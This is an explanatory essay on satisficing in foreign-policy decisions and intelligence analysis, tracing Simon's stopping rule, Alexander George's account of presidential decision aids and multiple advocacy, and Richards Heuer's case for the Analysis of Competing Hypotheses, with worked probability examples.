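# Satisficing as a Pitfall in Intelligence Analysis: Alexander George, Richards Heuer and the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

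## Satisficing in presidential decisions: Alexander George's account

Satisficing means considering options one after another and taking the first that is good enough, without looking for the best. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and organisations decide. Foreign policy scholars applied it to presidents, and a CIA author then applied it to intelligence analysts, who work out from incomplete reports what another government is doing or is likely to do.

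Alexander George (1920–2006) was a political scientist at Stanford who had earlier worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. His *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy* (1980) examines how presidents use information and advice. Richards Heuer worked at the CIA, and his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who wrote the book's introduction, counts Heuer among the four people who did most for the quality of the agency's analysis. Heuer was writing about how analysts settle on one explanation when the evidence is incomplete, and George's second chapter lists ways in which presidents settle on one policy with similarly incomplete information. Heuer thought that most of these applied to analysts too and that satisficing was the most prevalent. He offered a procedure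 called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses as the remedy.

### Simon's stopping rule

Simon's 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* challenged the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his surroundings well, has stable preferences, and can calculate which course of action will best satisfy them. Simon doubted that real people have the knowledge or computing skill this requires.

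In Simon's alternative, the chooser considers options one at a time and compares each with an aspiration level. Simon defined this level as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory", a phrase that Competition Policy International quotes in introducing its reprint of the article. The chooser stops at the first satisfactory option. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a chooser who starts with an impossible standard need not search forever.

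Suppose that a president's staff could propose ten responses to a border incident, and that each response, once somebody had studied it properly, would earn a score out of 100:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 48 | 62 | 74 | 55 | 81 | 39 | 68 | 92 | 70 | 57 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 70 rejects the first two options and accepts the third, worth 74, without studying the other seven. An optimizer studies all ten and picks the eighth, worth 92. The satisficer's choice is worth 18 points less but takes seven fewer studies. If the delay and staff time for each study subtract *c* points, the satisficer ends with 74 − 3*c* and the optimizer with 92 − 10*c*, so satisficing gives the better result whenever *c* is above 18/7, or about 2.6 points. The satisficer's result also depends on the aspiration level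 and on the order in which the options happen to come up. With an aspiration level of 80, the search would have continued to option 5. In a different order, the option worth 92 could have come first, whereas the optimizer would pick it in any order.

Nobody making a real decision knows the scores beforehand, which was a large part of Simon's point. He later wrote that people "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". Pfiffner (2005) quotes this line in *Presidential Decision Making*, a survey of research on the presidency.

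### What makes a president's choice hard

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) divided the work that precedes a decision into search, evaluation and choice. Search means gathering and sharing information and finding or inventing options. Evaluation means comparing those options against stated objectives and values. Choice covers the procedures and rules for picking one. Satisficing is a rule of choice, but it also determines when people stop searching and evaluating.

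*The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986), a chapter that draws on the 1980 book, describes two obstacles to doing all this thoroughly. The first is value complexity, which means that several important values are at stake and the president has no single scale on which to add them up. These values may be personal, political and organisational as well as national. The second is uncertainty, which for George included poor information about the situation and poor knowledge of what each option would lead to.

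Value complexity can make it impossible to identify a best option, even from a table of scores. Suppose option A scores 75 for deterring an opponent and 60 for keeping allies together, while option B scores 60 and 80. If deterrence carries a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and allied unity carries the rest, A totals 60 + 15*w* and B totals 80 − 20*w*. A scores higher only if *w* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A president who cannot say whether deterrence deserves 50 or 60 per cent of the weight therefore cannot say which option is best, however good the intelligence. He can still satisfice by setting a minimum for each value and taking the first option that meets both.

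People generally find such weighing hard. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, a study of George's work, review research in which people weighing unlike values, such as freedom and security, simplify the problem. Some compare the options on the most important value, discard the losers, and move on to the next value until one option is left. Others exaggerate the merits of their choice and disparage the rest, so that the sacrifice hurts less.

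George called this last habit bolstering and classed it, along with procrastination, as "defensive avoidance", a way of escaping the stress of a dilemma. He distinguished these defences from what he called analytical aids, including satisficing, which help a president with the intellectual task of deciding.

### The strategies

George's 1986 list has seven aids: satisficing, incrementalism, sequential decision making, consensus politics, historical analogy, reliance on ideology and general principles, and reliance on general beliefs about strategy and tactics. Heuer took his list of five from the 1980 book. It leaves out sequential decision making and has a single entry for principles and maxims.

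The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how satisficing might have led to a worse decision. On the day he learned of the Soviet missiles, President Kennedy leaned towards an air strike, which seemed likely to remove them. A president who wanted only a plan that would remove the missiles could have stopped there. Kennedy had his advisers keep working on options ranging from diplomacy to invasion, and several days later he chose a naval blockade.

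Incrementalism means considering only small departures from present policy. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials have too little information, time and money to examine much else, as Pfiffner recounts. The American build-up in Vietnam is a familiar example. Military advisers came first, then bombing, then marines to guard an air base, then combat units in large numbers. Officials could approve each step as a modest addition to the one before without deciding whether the United States should fight a large land war.

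A president who decides by consensus can choose what enough people want and will support without having to master the issue. George reported that Lyndon Johnson was very uncomfortable when none of his policy advisers wholly approved of a decision he had just made. But Johnson is an awkward example because Renshon and Renshon argue that he had already made up his mind about Vietnam and pressed his advisers to agree. If so, the consensus followed the decision and cannot explain it.

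On reasoning by analogy, Heuer cited the historian Ernest May, who found that American policymakers tend to try to avoid the previous generation's mistakes. In the 1930s they compared their situation to the years before the First World War and chose isolation, which might have kept the country out of the First World War but did nothing to prevent the Second. After 1945 they compared Communist aggression to Nazi aggression and chose containment. May added that policymakers looking for an analogy "tend to seize upon the first that comes to mind." This is satisficing applied to precedents, which suggests that the strategies overlap in practice even though they are listed separately.

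Relying on a principle or maxim is even faster, because anyone who holds one firmly has an answer before studying the country involved. In the arguments over Iraq, Iran and North Korea after the September 2001 attacks, some people held that the best defence is a strong offence, others that talking to adversaries reduces tension, and others that talks lend legitimacy to despotic regimes.

Heuer introduced these strategies as "less-than-optimal", which is partly fair, but George was more lenient. He wrote that these aids can make it easier for a policymaker to choose but can also harm the way he handles information. He warned that a president might resort to a favourite aid too early, or rely on it too heavily, and so lose the broader analysis that his advisers and departments could have given him. In the example of the ten options, stopping at the third is sensible if each further study would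 take a lot of resources, but it is a failure if the staff has the other seven studies ready and nobody asks for them.

Experiments give some support to George's worry about stopping early. Renshon and Renshon describe one in which people under threat of electric shock tended to offer solutions before they had considered the available alternatives. In another, two groups had the same time for a task, but the group told that it would have to hurry came up with fewer alternatives and thought less about consequences. George warned against relying on such work because the subjects were usually students, often tested alone and on simpler problems than a president's. He also cited case studies of real crises in which the quality of decision making stayed steady or even improved.

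### Multiple advocacy and its critics

George did not expect presidents to become optimizers. His remedy was organisational and aimed to improve what reaches them before they choose. Officials who want to keep their standing often bargain among themselves first and bring the president a single agreed proposal. Departments also look for evidence that favours the solution they already prefer. A footnote to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* gives an example from the political scientist I. M. Destler. Only the Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them, yet neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the bureaucratic consequences of recommending a change. President Nixon renounced the weapons after his staff's system of formal study requests brought the question to him.

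Multiple advocacy is meant to put such conflicts to use. George wanted the president to make sure that the main options each have an advocate, to help advocates who lack the resources to argue well, and to catch faults in the process before they affect the choice. The president acts as a magistrate who hears the debate and then decides. A senior aide, called the custodian, monitors the fairness of the process and stays out of the argument. The scheme takes time, and George conceded that a crisis makes it harder to carry out just when a balanced hearing matters most.

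Two major American decisions on Vietnam fit George's argument. In 1954 President Eisenhower had officials with different views debate in front of him and decided against sending ground troops. In 1965 President Johnson, whose manner discouraged debate, escalated the war. But the two presidents also faced different wars, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of the advisory system from that of other factors.

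Destler (1972) replied in *Comment: Some "Limits and Costs"* that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid very little attention to how its holder would get the leverage to perform it. George had pointed to Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant, as a model, but Destler thought Cutler's influence had fallen far short of what the role would require. On the drawbacks of open debate, Destler drew on Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, who had observed that a president choosing between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers. A Cabinet officer who has argued a case in front of colleagues loses prestige when the president rejects it, and the president, who still needs that officer to be credible and useful, will be slow to overrule him. Open debate can therefore produce more options but make some of them harder to choose. George published a rejoinder, but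 this is a real difficulty that better rules of debate would not remove.

Later tests supported the scheme but exposed some weaknesses. Moens's 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, examined four issues from the first two years of the Carter administration, including arms control and the fall of the Shah of Iran. He judged the scheme's basic principles sound, but found that it did not produce a range of options when Carter's advisers broadly agreed. In those cases the custodian could improve matters by joining the argument, which George's rules forbade. Thirty years after his original article, George returned to the subject with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They credited practices of this kind with uncovering avoidable errors, but acknowledged that presidents had applied them so unevenly that evaluation was difficult.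 That admission probably deserves more weight than the favorable finding, because George invented the scheme.

### How much searching is enough

By 1997 George had also softened his view of what a good decision requires. In a passage that Renshon and Renshon quote, he wrote that "a thorough canvassing of problems, information, and options is not always necessary" for a sound one. A leader in a crisis may legitimately steer discussion away from options he has already discarded for good reasons and towards the points on which he needs help. His example was Kennedy in 1962, who ruled out an accommodating response to the missiles and had the group concentrate on firmer ones. Kennedy had analysed the consequences of accommodation before he ruled it out, so he skipped only a second look at it. The passage does not justify a president who takes the first tolerable plan and never asks about others.

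George's account leaves open how to tell whether a president has searched enough, and an early reviewer raised a similar problem. Fortmann (1981), in *George, Alexander L., Presidential Decision Making in Foreign Policy*, called the book excellent and indispensable but found it extremely regrettable that George had not defined rationality. He asked how one can speak of high-quality or low-quality decisions without a working concept of reason. He also thought the historical examples were numerous, ill-assorted and often superficial.

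George was reticent because, as he wrote in the 1980 book, calling an actor rational means little more than that the actor tries to choose what he hopes will further his values. That is a good reason not to use rationality as a standard, but it does not provide another standard, and the lack of one matters particularly for satisficing. A critic who says that a president settled for less than the best needs some idea of the best, and under value complexity there may be no agreed scale for identifying it. The critic can still show that a president stopped searching while he had time, advisers and untried options left. George's account is well suited to making that charge against a particular decision, but it offers no way to measure what presidents in general lose by stopping early.

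## Accepting the first adequate hypothesis: Heuer's argument and its critics

An analyst who has to explain why a foreign army is moving towards a border must also search through options and then stop, but here the options are explanations. Heuer used the word "hypothesis" for any potential explanation or conclusion that an analyst can test against evidence. *Strategies for Analytical Judgment*, chapter 4 of his 1999 book, begins with three ways of generating hypotheses. In situational logic, the analyst starts from the facts of the case and traces causes and effects, or a foreign leader's goals and means. In applying theory, the analyst uses a generalisation from many cases, such as the claim that rapid economic development destabilises feudal societies. In comparison, the analyst uses one or a few precedents to fill gaps in the present case.

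Ideally, Heuer wrote, analysts would generate a full set of hypotheses, evaluate each one systematically and pick the one that best fits the data. He thought most of them do something closer to satisficing. They pick the answer that looks most likely, collect and sort evidence by whether it supports that answer, and accept the answer if the fit is reasonable. Careful analysts then look quickly at other possibilities and any leftover evidence. Heuer also noted that analysts, unlike the presidents on George's list, can avoid choosing by describing the situation, setting out the possibilities and leaving the reader to judge.

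His case against this routine makes five claims:

- Analysts commonly work this way.
- A single hypothesis filters what they notice.
- People think of too few hypotheses.
- Most evidence fits several hypotheses at once.
- Evidence against a hypothesis tells an analyst more than evidence for it.

If all five are true, an analyst can pile up support for a wrong answer and never find out that it is wrong.

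### What analysts do

Heuer offered the claim about common practice as a suggestion, "based on personal experience and discussions with analysts". *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), an article on how armies mislead each other, gives some idea of what such discussions involved. Heuer presented laboratory findings on bias to experienced analysts in training courses, and they broadly agreed that the same processes affected their work. He also repeated several of the experiments in class, but called these small, informal demonstrations and did not report the results. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but it does not show that "most" analysis follows the routine, because nobody counted, and people who have just heard a lecture about a bias may be quick to recognise it in themselves.

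The routine is also not quite satisficing in Simon's sense. An analyst who begins with the likeliest answer has already compared it with others, at least briefly, and a careful analyst reviews the alternatives again at the end. Heuer called the practice "very similar" to satisficing, and his description supports little more than that.

The claim about filtering has better support, but filtering is also useful. Heuer considered tentative hypotheses essential because they tell an analyst which of many reports to read closely. He cited research on doctors in which those who stressed thorough data collection made significantly less accurate diagnoses than those who used other methods, such as forming and testing hypotheses. But an analyst who filters reports this way may never properly read one that would have suggested a different answer. Evidence that arrives in small pieces is also easy to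 fit into an existing view one piece at a time. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, according to Heuer, American analysts hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and did not consider the accumulated evidence.

Heuer based his claim that people think of too few hypotheses on three years of experiments by Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma, and he called people's performance "woefully inadequate". But some famous failures had a different cause. Jack Davis, in an essay that Bruce (2016) introduced in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, recalled a senior CIA analyst who said in August 1978 that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation. The Shah lost power five months later. The analyst had followed Iran for more than twenty years and had clearly thought of revolution, since the assessment explicitly rejected it.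 Heuer himself attributed the error to specialists' general beliefs that authoritarian rulers will use force to defend their position and that popular agitation cannot overthrow a ruler who has the full support of effective security forces.

### How much a piece of evidence tells

Heuer's most useful idea in the chapter is diagnosticity, the extent to which an item of evidence helps an analyst judge the relative likelihood of rival hypotheses. Heuer explained it in words, but statisticians have a measure for it called the likelihood ratio. For evidence E and hypotheses H1 and H2, it is

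P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

or the probability of seeing the evidence if H1 is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H2 is true. Multiplying the odds that an analyst gave H1 over H2 beforehand by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them where they were.

His example was a high temperature, which helps a doctor to tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. Suppose that 90 per cent of influenza patients, 85 per cent of pneumonia patients and 2 per cent of healthy people have a fever. The likelihood ratio for influenza over good health is 0.90/0.02, or 45. If the odds of influenza were 1 to 9 before the doctor took the temperature, the fever raises them to 5 to 1. The ratio for influenza over pneumonia is only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so if the two illnesses were equally likely before, they remain almost equally likely. A doctor who was thinking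 only of influenza would be right to record the fever as support for it, but the fever supports pneumonia almost as well.

Heuer thought that intelligence evidence normally fits more than one hypothesis. Many of the indicators used to warn of an attack, for example, also fit a bluff meant to apply diplomatic pressure. The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* addressed this problem by assessing 123 warning indicators against seven hypotheses, ranging from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Suppose that each of ten reports has a 90 per cent chance of appearing before an attack and an 80 per cent chance of appearing during a bluff, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.125. Even if the reports are independent, all ten together raise even odds of an attack only to about 3.2 to 1. A single report with a ratio of 10 would raise them to 10 to 1.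 This part of Heuer's argument is sound regardless of how many analysts satisfice.

### Wason's number puzzle

To show that people look for confirmation, Heuer described an experiment that the psychologist P. C. Wason published in 1960. Wason gave his subjects the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it. They could propose as many sequences as they liked, and he told them whether each one fitted the rule. They were to stop only when they believed they had found it.

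The rule was any three ascending numbers. A subject who suspected ascending even numbers would typically try a sequence such as 8-10-14, hear that it fitted, and grow more confident. Trying 1-3-5 would have exposed the mistake. Only six of the 29 subjects announced the correct rule on their first attempt. When Howard Weiss and Patrick Knight repeated the task in 1980, in research on self-esteem, none of their 51 subjects got it right on the first attempt.

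Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, explained these results differently. In their view, the subjects were following a "positive test strategy", which means checking cases where they expected the answer to be yes. Such a check can prove a hypothesis wrong, because the answer may be no. It could not do so in Wason's puzzle because his rule was broader than the ones people usually guess. Every sequence that increases by two is also ascending, so someone who tests "increasing by two" only with examples of it will always get a yes. If the rule had been "three even numbers", the same person could have tried 1-3-5 as an example of increasing by two and learned at once that the guess was wrong.

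Intelligence problems often favour positive tests because the events that matter are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 past military exercises turned into attacks. An analyst's rule marks 50 of the 1,000 as dangerous, and 30 of those did become attacks. The rule therefore misclassifies 20 of the 50 exercises it marks and 20 of the 950 it does not. Checking a marked exercise has a 40 per cent chance of exposing an error, while checking an unmarked one has a chance of about 2 per cent. In this example, the supposedly biased strategy of checking marked exercises is a much faster way to discover that the rule is faulty.

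Klayman and Ha also described a version of the puzzle, by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, that people solved much more often. Instead of answering yes or no, as Wason had, the experimenters called ascending sequences "DAX" and all others "MED". Subjects treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and tested each with examples they expected to fit. They made even fewer negative tests than usual. The result supports Heuer's advice to consider several hypotheses together but counts against his view that people must first learn to seek disconfirmation.

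People may also be better at disconfirming than the original puzzle suggests. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) reports experiments in which undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but changed strategy when they also had to generate them. Analysts usually have to do both, so Heuer's worry may still apply to them, though for a narrower reason than a general human preference for confirmation. Heuer expected psychologists to complain that he had oversimplified, and on this point they had reason to. An earlier version of the chapter appeared in 1981, before Klayman and Ha's article, but the 1999 edition still presented Wason's result without their objection.

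### Whether disconfirming evidence is special

The puzzle rests on the logical point that a thousand observations consistent with a hypothesis cannot prove it, since they may also be consistent with another, but one incompatible observation can refute it. Refutation requires a reliable observation that the hypothesis strictly rules out, and Heuer conceded that intelligence evidence seldom meets this standard. It usually makes a hypothesis unlikely but still possible. He thought this weakened the conclusions an analyst could draw from trying to eliminate hypotheses, but did not justify trying to confirm them.

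This concession weakens his argument more than he allowed. Suppose that soldiers' leave continues as normal in 90 per cent of exercises and 5 per cent of preparations for attack. A report of normal leave then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of an exercise. It is strong evidence for an exercise and against an attack, and the analyst gains nothing by classing it as disconfirming. An analyst should look for evidence with a ratio far from 1, whichever hypothesis it favours.

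Deception makes elimination riskier still. Heuer's 1981 article cites Barton Whaley, who studied strategic surprise and found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an intended attack. The enemy believed all five of the fabricated plans and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as fabrications. An analyst who made the same judgments and treated them as decisive would have eliminated the correct hypothesis in nine of the ten cases.

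### Stopping early and weighing unfairly

Heuer discussed satisficing and confirmation bias together, as though the first led to the second. Satisficing is a rule for when to stop searching, while confirmation bias is a fault in how people look for evidence or weigh it, so an analyst can show either without the other.

An analyst can satisfice without favouring her hypothesis. She might take the first explanation that comes to mind, that the troops are on exercise, and try hard to disprove it. She asks what she would see if they were preparing to attack, requests new photographs of ammunition depots and field hospitals, and will drop the explanation if they show signs of such preparation. When the photographs look normal, she stops there, without asking whether the troops might have come to put down a local revolt.

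A colleague lists five explanations and studies them all. Two reports each double the odds of his favourite over its main rival, and two others each divide those odds by four. If he starts from even odds and counts all four reports, he should end at 1 to 4 against his favourite. Instead, he decides that the two unwelcome reports come from unreliable sources, ignores them, and ends at 4 to 1 in favour. His conclusion is wrong even though his search was complete. A longer list of hypotheses might have helped the first analyst, but this colleague already has a longer list.

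The 1973 failure looks more like the colleague's error. On 6 October the CIA told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that war between Israel and its neighbours was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun. According to Davis, the supervisor of the military analysts explained ten years later that they had been alert to the possibility of war but had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for a second and then a third, and by then the fighting had started. They already had the correct hypothesis but kept raising the standard of proof for it. One man's recollection is weak evidence, and Davis himself warned that anecdotes are no substitute for surveys or controlled experiments, but the failure is still a poor example of stopping at the first adequate answer.

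### Can an explanation be good enough?

Some researchers regard satisficing as a sensible response to a world that nobody can fully describe. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of work and distinguished two kinds of situation. Under risk, the chooser knows every option, every possible outcome and its probability, and satisficing usually does worse than optimizing. Under uncertainty, nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, so there is no optimum to calculate, and satisficing can do better than more complex strategies.

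Most questions about foreign intentions are of the uncertain kind, which gives Heuer's opponents a strong argument. No analyst can list everything another government might be planning, so the "full set" of hypotheses is unattainable and everyone needs some rule for when to stop. Each extra hypothesis takes time and requires more guesses about how well the evidence fits it. An experienced analyst's first answer is also often right. Davis, who had seen such answers fail badly, still wrote that an expert's mental model "regularly produces satisfactory judgments", because events usually continue in the same direction. On this view, Heuer should have compared everyday practice with other workable methods on new cases, rather than with an ideal that nobody can follow.

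But this defence was developed for choosing actions. A blockade that achieves most of what a president wants is worthwhile even if another plan would have achieved more. An explanation is usually either right or wrong, because troops are either there to attack or they are not. An estimate of 90,000 soldiers can be nearly right when the true number is 100,000, but answers to questions about intentions rarely can.

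A satisficer choosing among policies can see that an option scores 74 and passes a standard of 70 without knowing what the other options score, but the probability of an explanation depends on its rivals. Suppose the reports on hand had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the troops are on exercise and a 10 per cent chance if they are about to attack. If these are the only possibilities and were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an exercise is 0.8/0.9, or 89 per cent. Now somebody suggests a bluff, which was just as likely beforehand and also had an 80 per cent chance of producing the reports. The probability of an exercise falls to 0.8/1.7, or 47 per cent, although it fits the evidence as well as before. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a "reasonable fit" that an explanation is good enough without at least some search for rivals.

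The defence does apply to the decision to stop working, because that decision is an action. If the first answer is right 80 per cent of the time, and another week of comparing hypotheses would raise that to 90 per cent, the extra week would prevent a mistake in one case out of ten. That may not justify delaying a routine report, but for a warning of war it could far outweigh the harm of the delay, as long as the warning still arrived before the war began. Analysts can therefore reasonably satisfice on effort if the confidence they report reflects how much work they did.

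### Three wartime successes

Heuer closed the chapter with evidence that comparing hypotheses works. He took it from Frank Stech's *Political and Military Intention Estimation* (1979), a report for the US Office of Naval Research on why intelligence analysis succeeds and fails. Stech found many accounts of success, but only three explained the analysts' methods in enough detail to be useful. All three came from the Second World War and concerned the analysis of German propaganda, the prediction of German submarine movements, and estimates of the German air force's future capabilities and intentions. In each case, according to Stech, the analysts had formulated competing hypotheses about the enemy and tested them against one another.

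Alexander George wrote the account of propaganda analysis. He published *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* at RAND in 1955 and a book on the subject in 1959. The book examined the work of the US Federal Communications Commission, whose analysts studied German broadcasts during the war. According to *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review in the CIA's files, he presented twenty case studies and used German documents that became available later to check the analysts' inferences.

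When German propaganda began to promise retaliation, British analysts had to decide whether a new weapon existed or the promise was empty. They reasoned that the regime would not deliberately mislead its own people about an increase in German power, and that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would avoid making the promise too long before he could keep it. They concluded that the weapon was real and used the timing of the promise to estimate when it would arrive. The propaganda was valuable evidence because it would probably have been different if there had been no weapon.

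George's book also describes a failure that illustrates Heuer's point about filters. Nobody had briefed the American analysts to look for signs of German concern about North Africa, where the Allies landed in 1942. They kept looking for signs that the Germans expected a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

Three successes cannot show that comparing hypotheses caused them. Stech did not compare them with failures in which analysts had used the same method, and the British officers who tracked submarines could also read decrypted German signals for much of the war. Good evidence can sometimes be enough without formally comparing hypotheses. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis, describes how American analysts in November 1950 inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered Korea, when other intelligence organisations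 were reporting 18,000. Stech also did not remain wholly independent of Heuer for long. In the preface to a later report, *Estimates of Peacetime Soviet Naval Intentions*, he thanked Heuer for sharing his articles and thoughts on the psychology of analysis.

The cases show that analysts can compare hypotheses under wartime pressure. Heuer thought they seldom did, because it is hard to keep several explanations in mind while checking every report against each of them. He designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to make this easier.

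## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses: the procedure and its uses

An analyst using ACH draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks in each cell whether that item is consistent with that hypothesis. Heuer set out the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, chapter 8 of his 1999 book. In *The Future of “Alternative Analysis”*, a 2007 conference talk, he said that he had originally developed it more than twenty years earlier to analyse deception. That probably explains why so many of the steps deal with evidence that an opponent might have hidden or planted.

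### The eight steps

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses. Heuer wanted a group of analysts with different backgrounds to do this, and to name every possibility, however remote, before anyone judged how likely it was. The step is meant to counter the satisficer's habit of starting from a single explanation. Heuer set no fixed number but advised considering more hypotheses when the uncertainty is greater or the conclusion matters more for policy. With more than seven, the analyst may have to group some together.

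The group then decides which hypotheses deserve detailed study. Heuer distinguished an unproven hypothesis, which has no evidence for it, from a disproved one, which has positive evidence against it. Analysts should reject only disproved hypotheses. An analyst who rejects an unproven one also stops looking for evidence that might support it, so she is unlikely to find any. Deception is the clearest example, because a well-run deception leaves few traces. The rule cannot be absolute, since nobody could disprove a perfect deception, and Heuer let analysts reject the possibility of deception once a systematic search had found no evidence of it.

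Step 2 is to list the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Heuer included the analyst's own assumptions about, say, a foreign leader's goals, because these often drive the final judgment. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what she should expect to see, or not to see, if it were true. This counters the filtering that comes from having only one hypothesis, because she looks for different things under each. It also makes her notice what is missing, such as preparations that an army about to attack would already have made.

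Step 3 is to fill in the matrix, the step Heuer thought analysts were most likely to misunderstand. The analyst works across the rows, marking one item of evidence against every hypothesis before moving to the next. If she worked down the columns, she could start with her favourite hypothesis and keep finding items that fitted it, as satisficers do. Working across, she sees at once whether an item fits the rival hypotheses just as well, and so whether it has any diagnosticity. Heuer gave a sample matrix, with invented evidence, on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein was consistent with every hypothesis, since he might threaten retaliation and do nothing, or rule it out and then strike.

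In Step 4 the analyst refines the matrix. She rewords the hypotheses, merges any that the evidence cannot distinguish, and adds factors that have influenced her judgement but were not listed. She also deletes items with no diagnostic value but keeps a record of them. A large collection of evidence that seemed to support her preferred hypothesis may shrink to two or three useful items.

The analyst waits until Step 5 to read down the columns and judge each hypothesis as a whole, looking first for reasons to reject it. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Heuer gave the pluses much less weight to counter confirmation bias. He called the result only a rough ranking because some items of evidence matter more than others and a minus does not show how badly an item fits.

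For the same reason, Heuer told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." Each mark is shorthand for longer reasoning, and the matrix contains only what the analyst put there. Heuer thought that an analyst who disagrees with the result must have left out something that influences her, and should add it. This is sensible, but it also lets a biased analyst add rows until her preferred hypothesis comes out ahead. The main protection is that colleagues can see the new rows and challenge them.

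Step 6 is to ask what would happen to the conclusion if one of the few decisive items of evidence were wrong, misleading or planted. A satisficer is unlikely to ask this, because his conclusion seems to rest on many reports. Step 7 is to report how likely all the hypotheses are, so that readers do not stop at the first one either. Heuer observed that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55 to an 85 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves a 15 to 45 per cent chance that a decision based on it will go wrong.

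Step 8 is to name in advance the developments that would change the assessment. Heuer thought this would make it harder for analysts to explain those developments away later. But the military analysts of 1973 had a sign in mind, and when it appeared they waited for another. They might have acted on the first sign if they had put it on a written list that other people had read, though the procedure doesn't force analysts to act on their lists.

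### Troops on a border

The following example and its numbers are invented. Troops mass on a border, and an analyst considers three hypotheses: an attack, a bluff and an exercise. Each figure is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a given hypothesis is true. If the probability is below 0.5, she treats the evidence as inconsistent with that hypothesis and marks it with a minus.

| Evidence | Attack | Bluff | Exercise |
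|---|---|---|---|
| Troop movement | 0.9 (+) | 0.9 (+) | 0.9 (+) |
| Reservists called up | 0.8 (+) | 0.6 (+) | 0.2 (−) |
| No field hospitals seen | 0.3 (−) | 0.8 (+) | 0.8 (+) |

A satisficer who starts with the attack hypothesis finds that the troop movement and the reservists both fit it, and stops. If the three hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, attack is now the most likely, at 50 per cent. But the troop movement contributed nothing to that lead, and he never asked about field hospitals, which an army expecting casualties would normally set up.

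An analyst using ACH deletes the troop movement at Step 4 and counts the minuses. Attack and exercise have one each and bluff has none, so bluff leads.

Bayes' rule uses the figures themselves. For each hypothesis H, it multiplies the prior probability, which is how likely H was before the evidence came in, by the probability of each item under H. It then divides by the total for all the hypotheses:

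P(H | E1, E2, E3) = P(H) × P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H) × P(E3 | H) / (sum of the same product for every hypothesis)

This version assumes that the items are independent under each hypothesis. Multiplying the three likelihoods gives 0.216 for attack, 0.432 for bluff and 0.144 for exercise. With equal priors, bluff leads again. But if 10 per cent of similar past build-ups were preparations for attack, 20 per cent were bluffs and 70 per cent were exercises, then using these base rates as the priors puts exercise in the lead.

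| Method | Attack | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inconsistent items | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bayes' rule, equal priors | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| Bayes' rule, base rates of 10, 20 and 70% | 10% | 41% | 48% |

The evidence is three times as likely under bluff as under exercise (0.432/0.144), so exercise is the more probable explanation whenever exercises are more than three times as common as bluffs. An analyst who does not know the exact base rates can still ask whether exercises are that much more common.

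The field hospitals show why Step 6 matters. Suppose somebody misread the photographs and they did show hospitals. The chance of seeing hospitals is 0.7 under attack and 0.2 under each of the other hypotheses, so with the same base rates the probability of attack rises from 10 to 52 per cent. The analyst should therefore have the photographs checked before she reports anything. Step 7 matters too, because a government that hears only "probably an exercise" will not learn that there is a one in ten chance of attack.

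### What the count leaves out

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, objected that ACH gives no guidance on how to revise prior beliefs and may therefore lead analysts to neglect base rates. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), an expert committee's report on what social science could offer American intelligence agencies, raised the same problem. In the border example, the count favours bluff whatever the base rates are. Under Heuer's broad definition of evidence, the analyst could partly correct for this by adding a row reading "most build-ups are exercises" and marking it against attack and bluff, which would leave bluff and exercise tied at one minus each. But she would enter the same marks whether exercises made up 70 per cent of past cases or 95 per cent.

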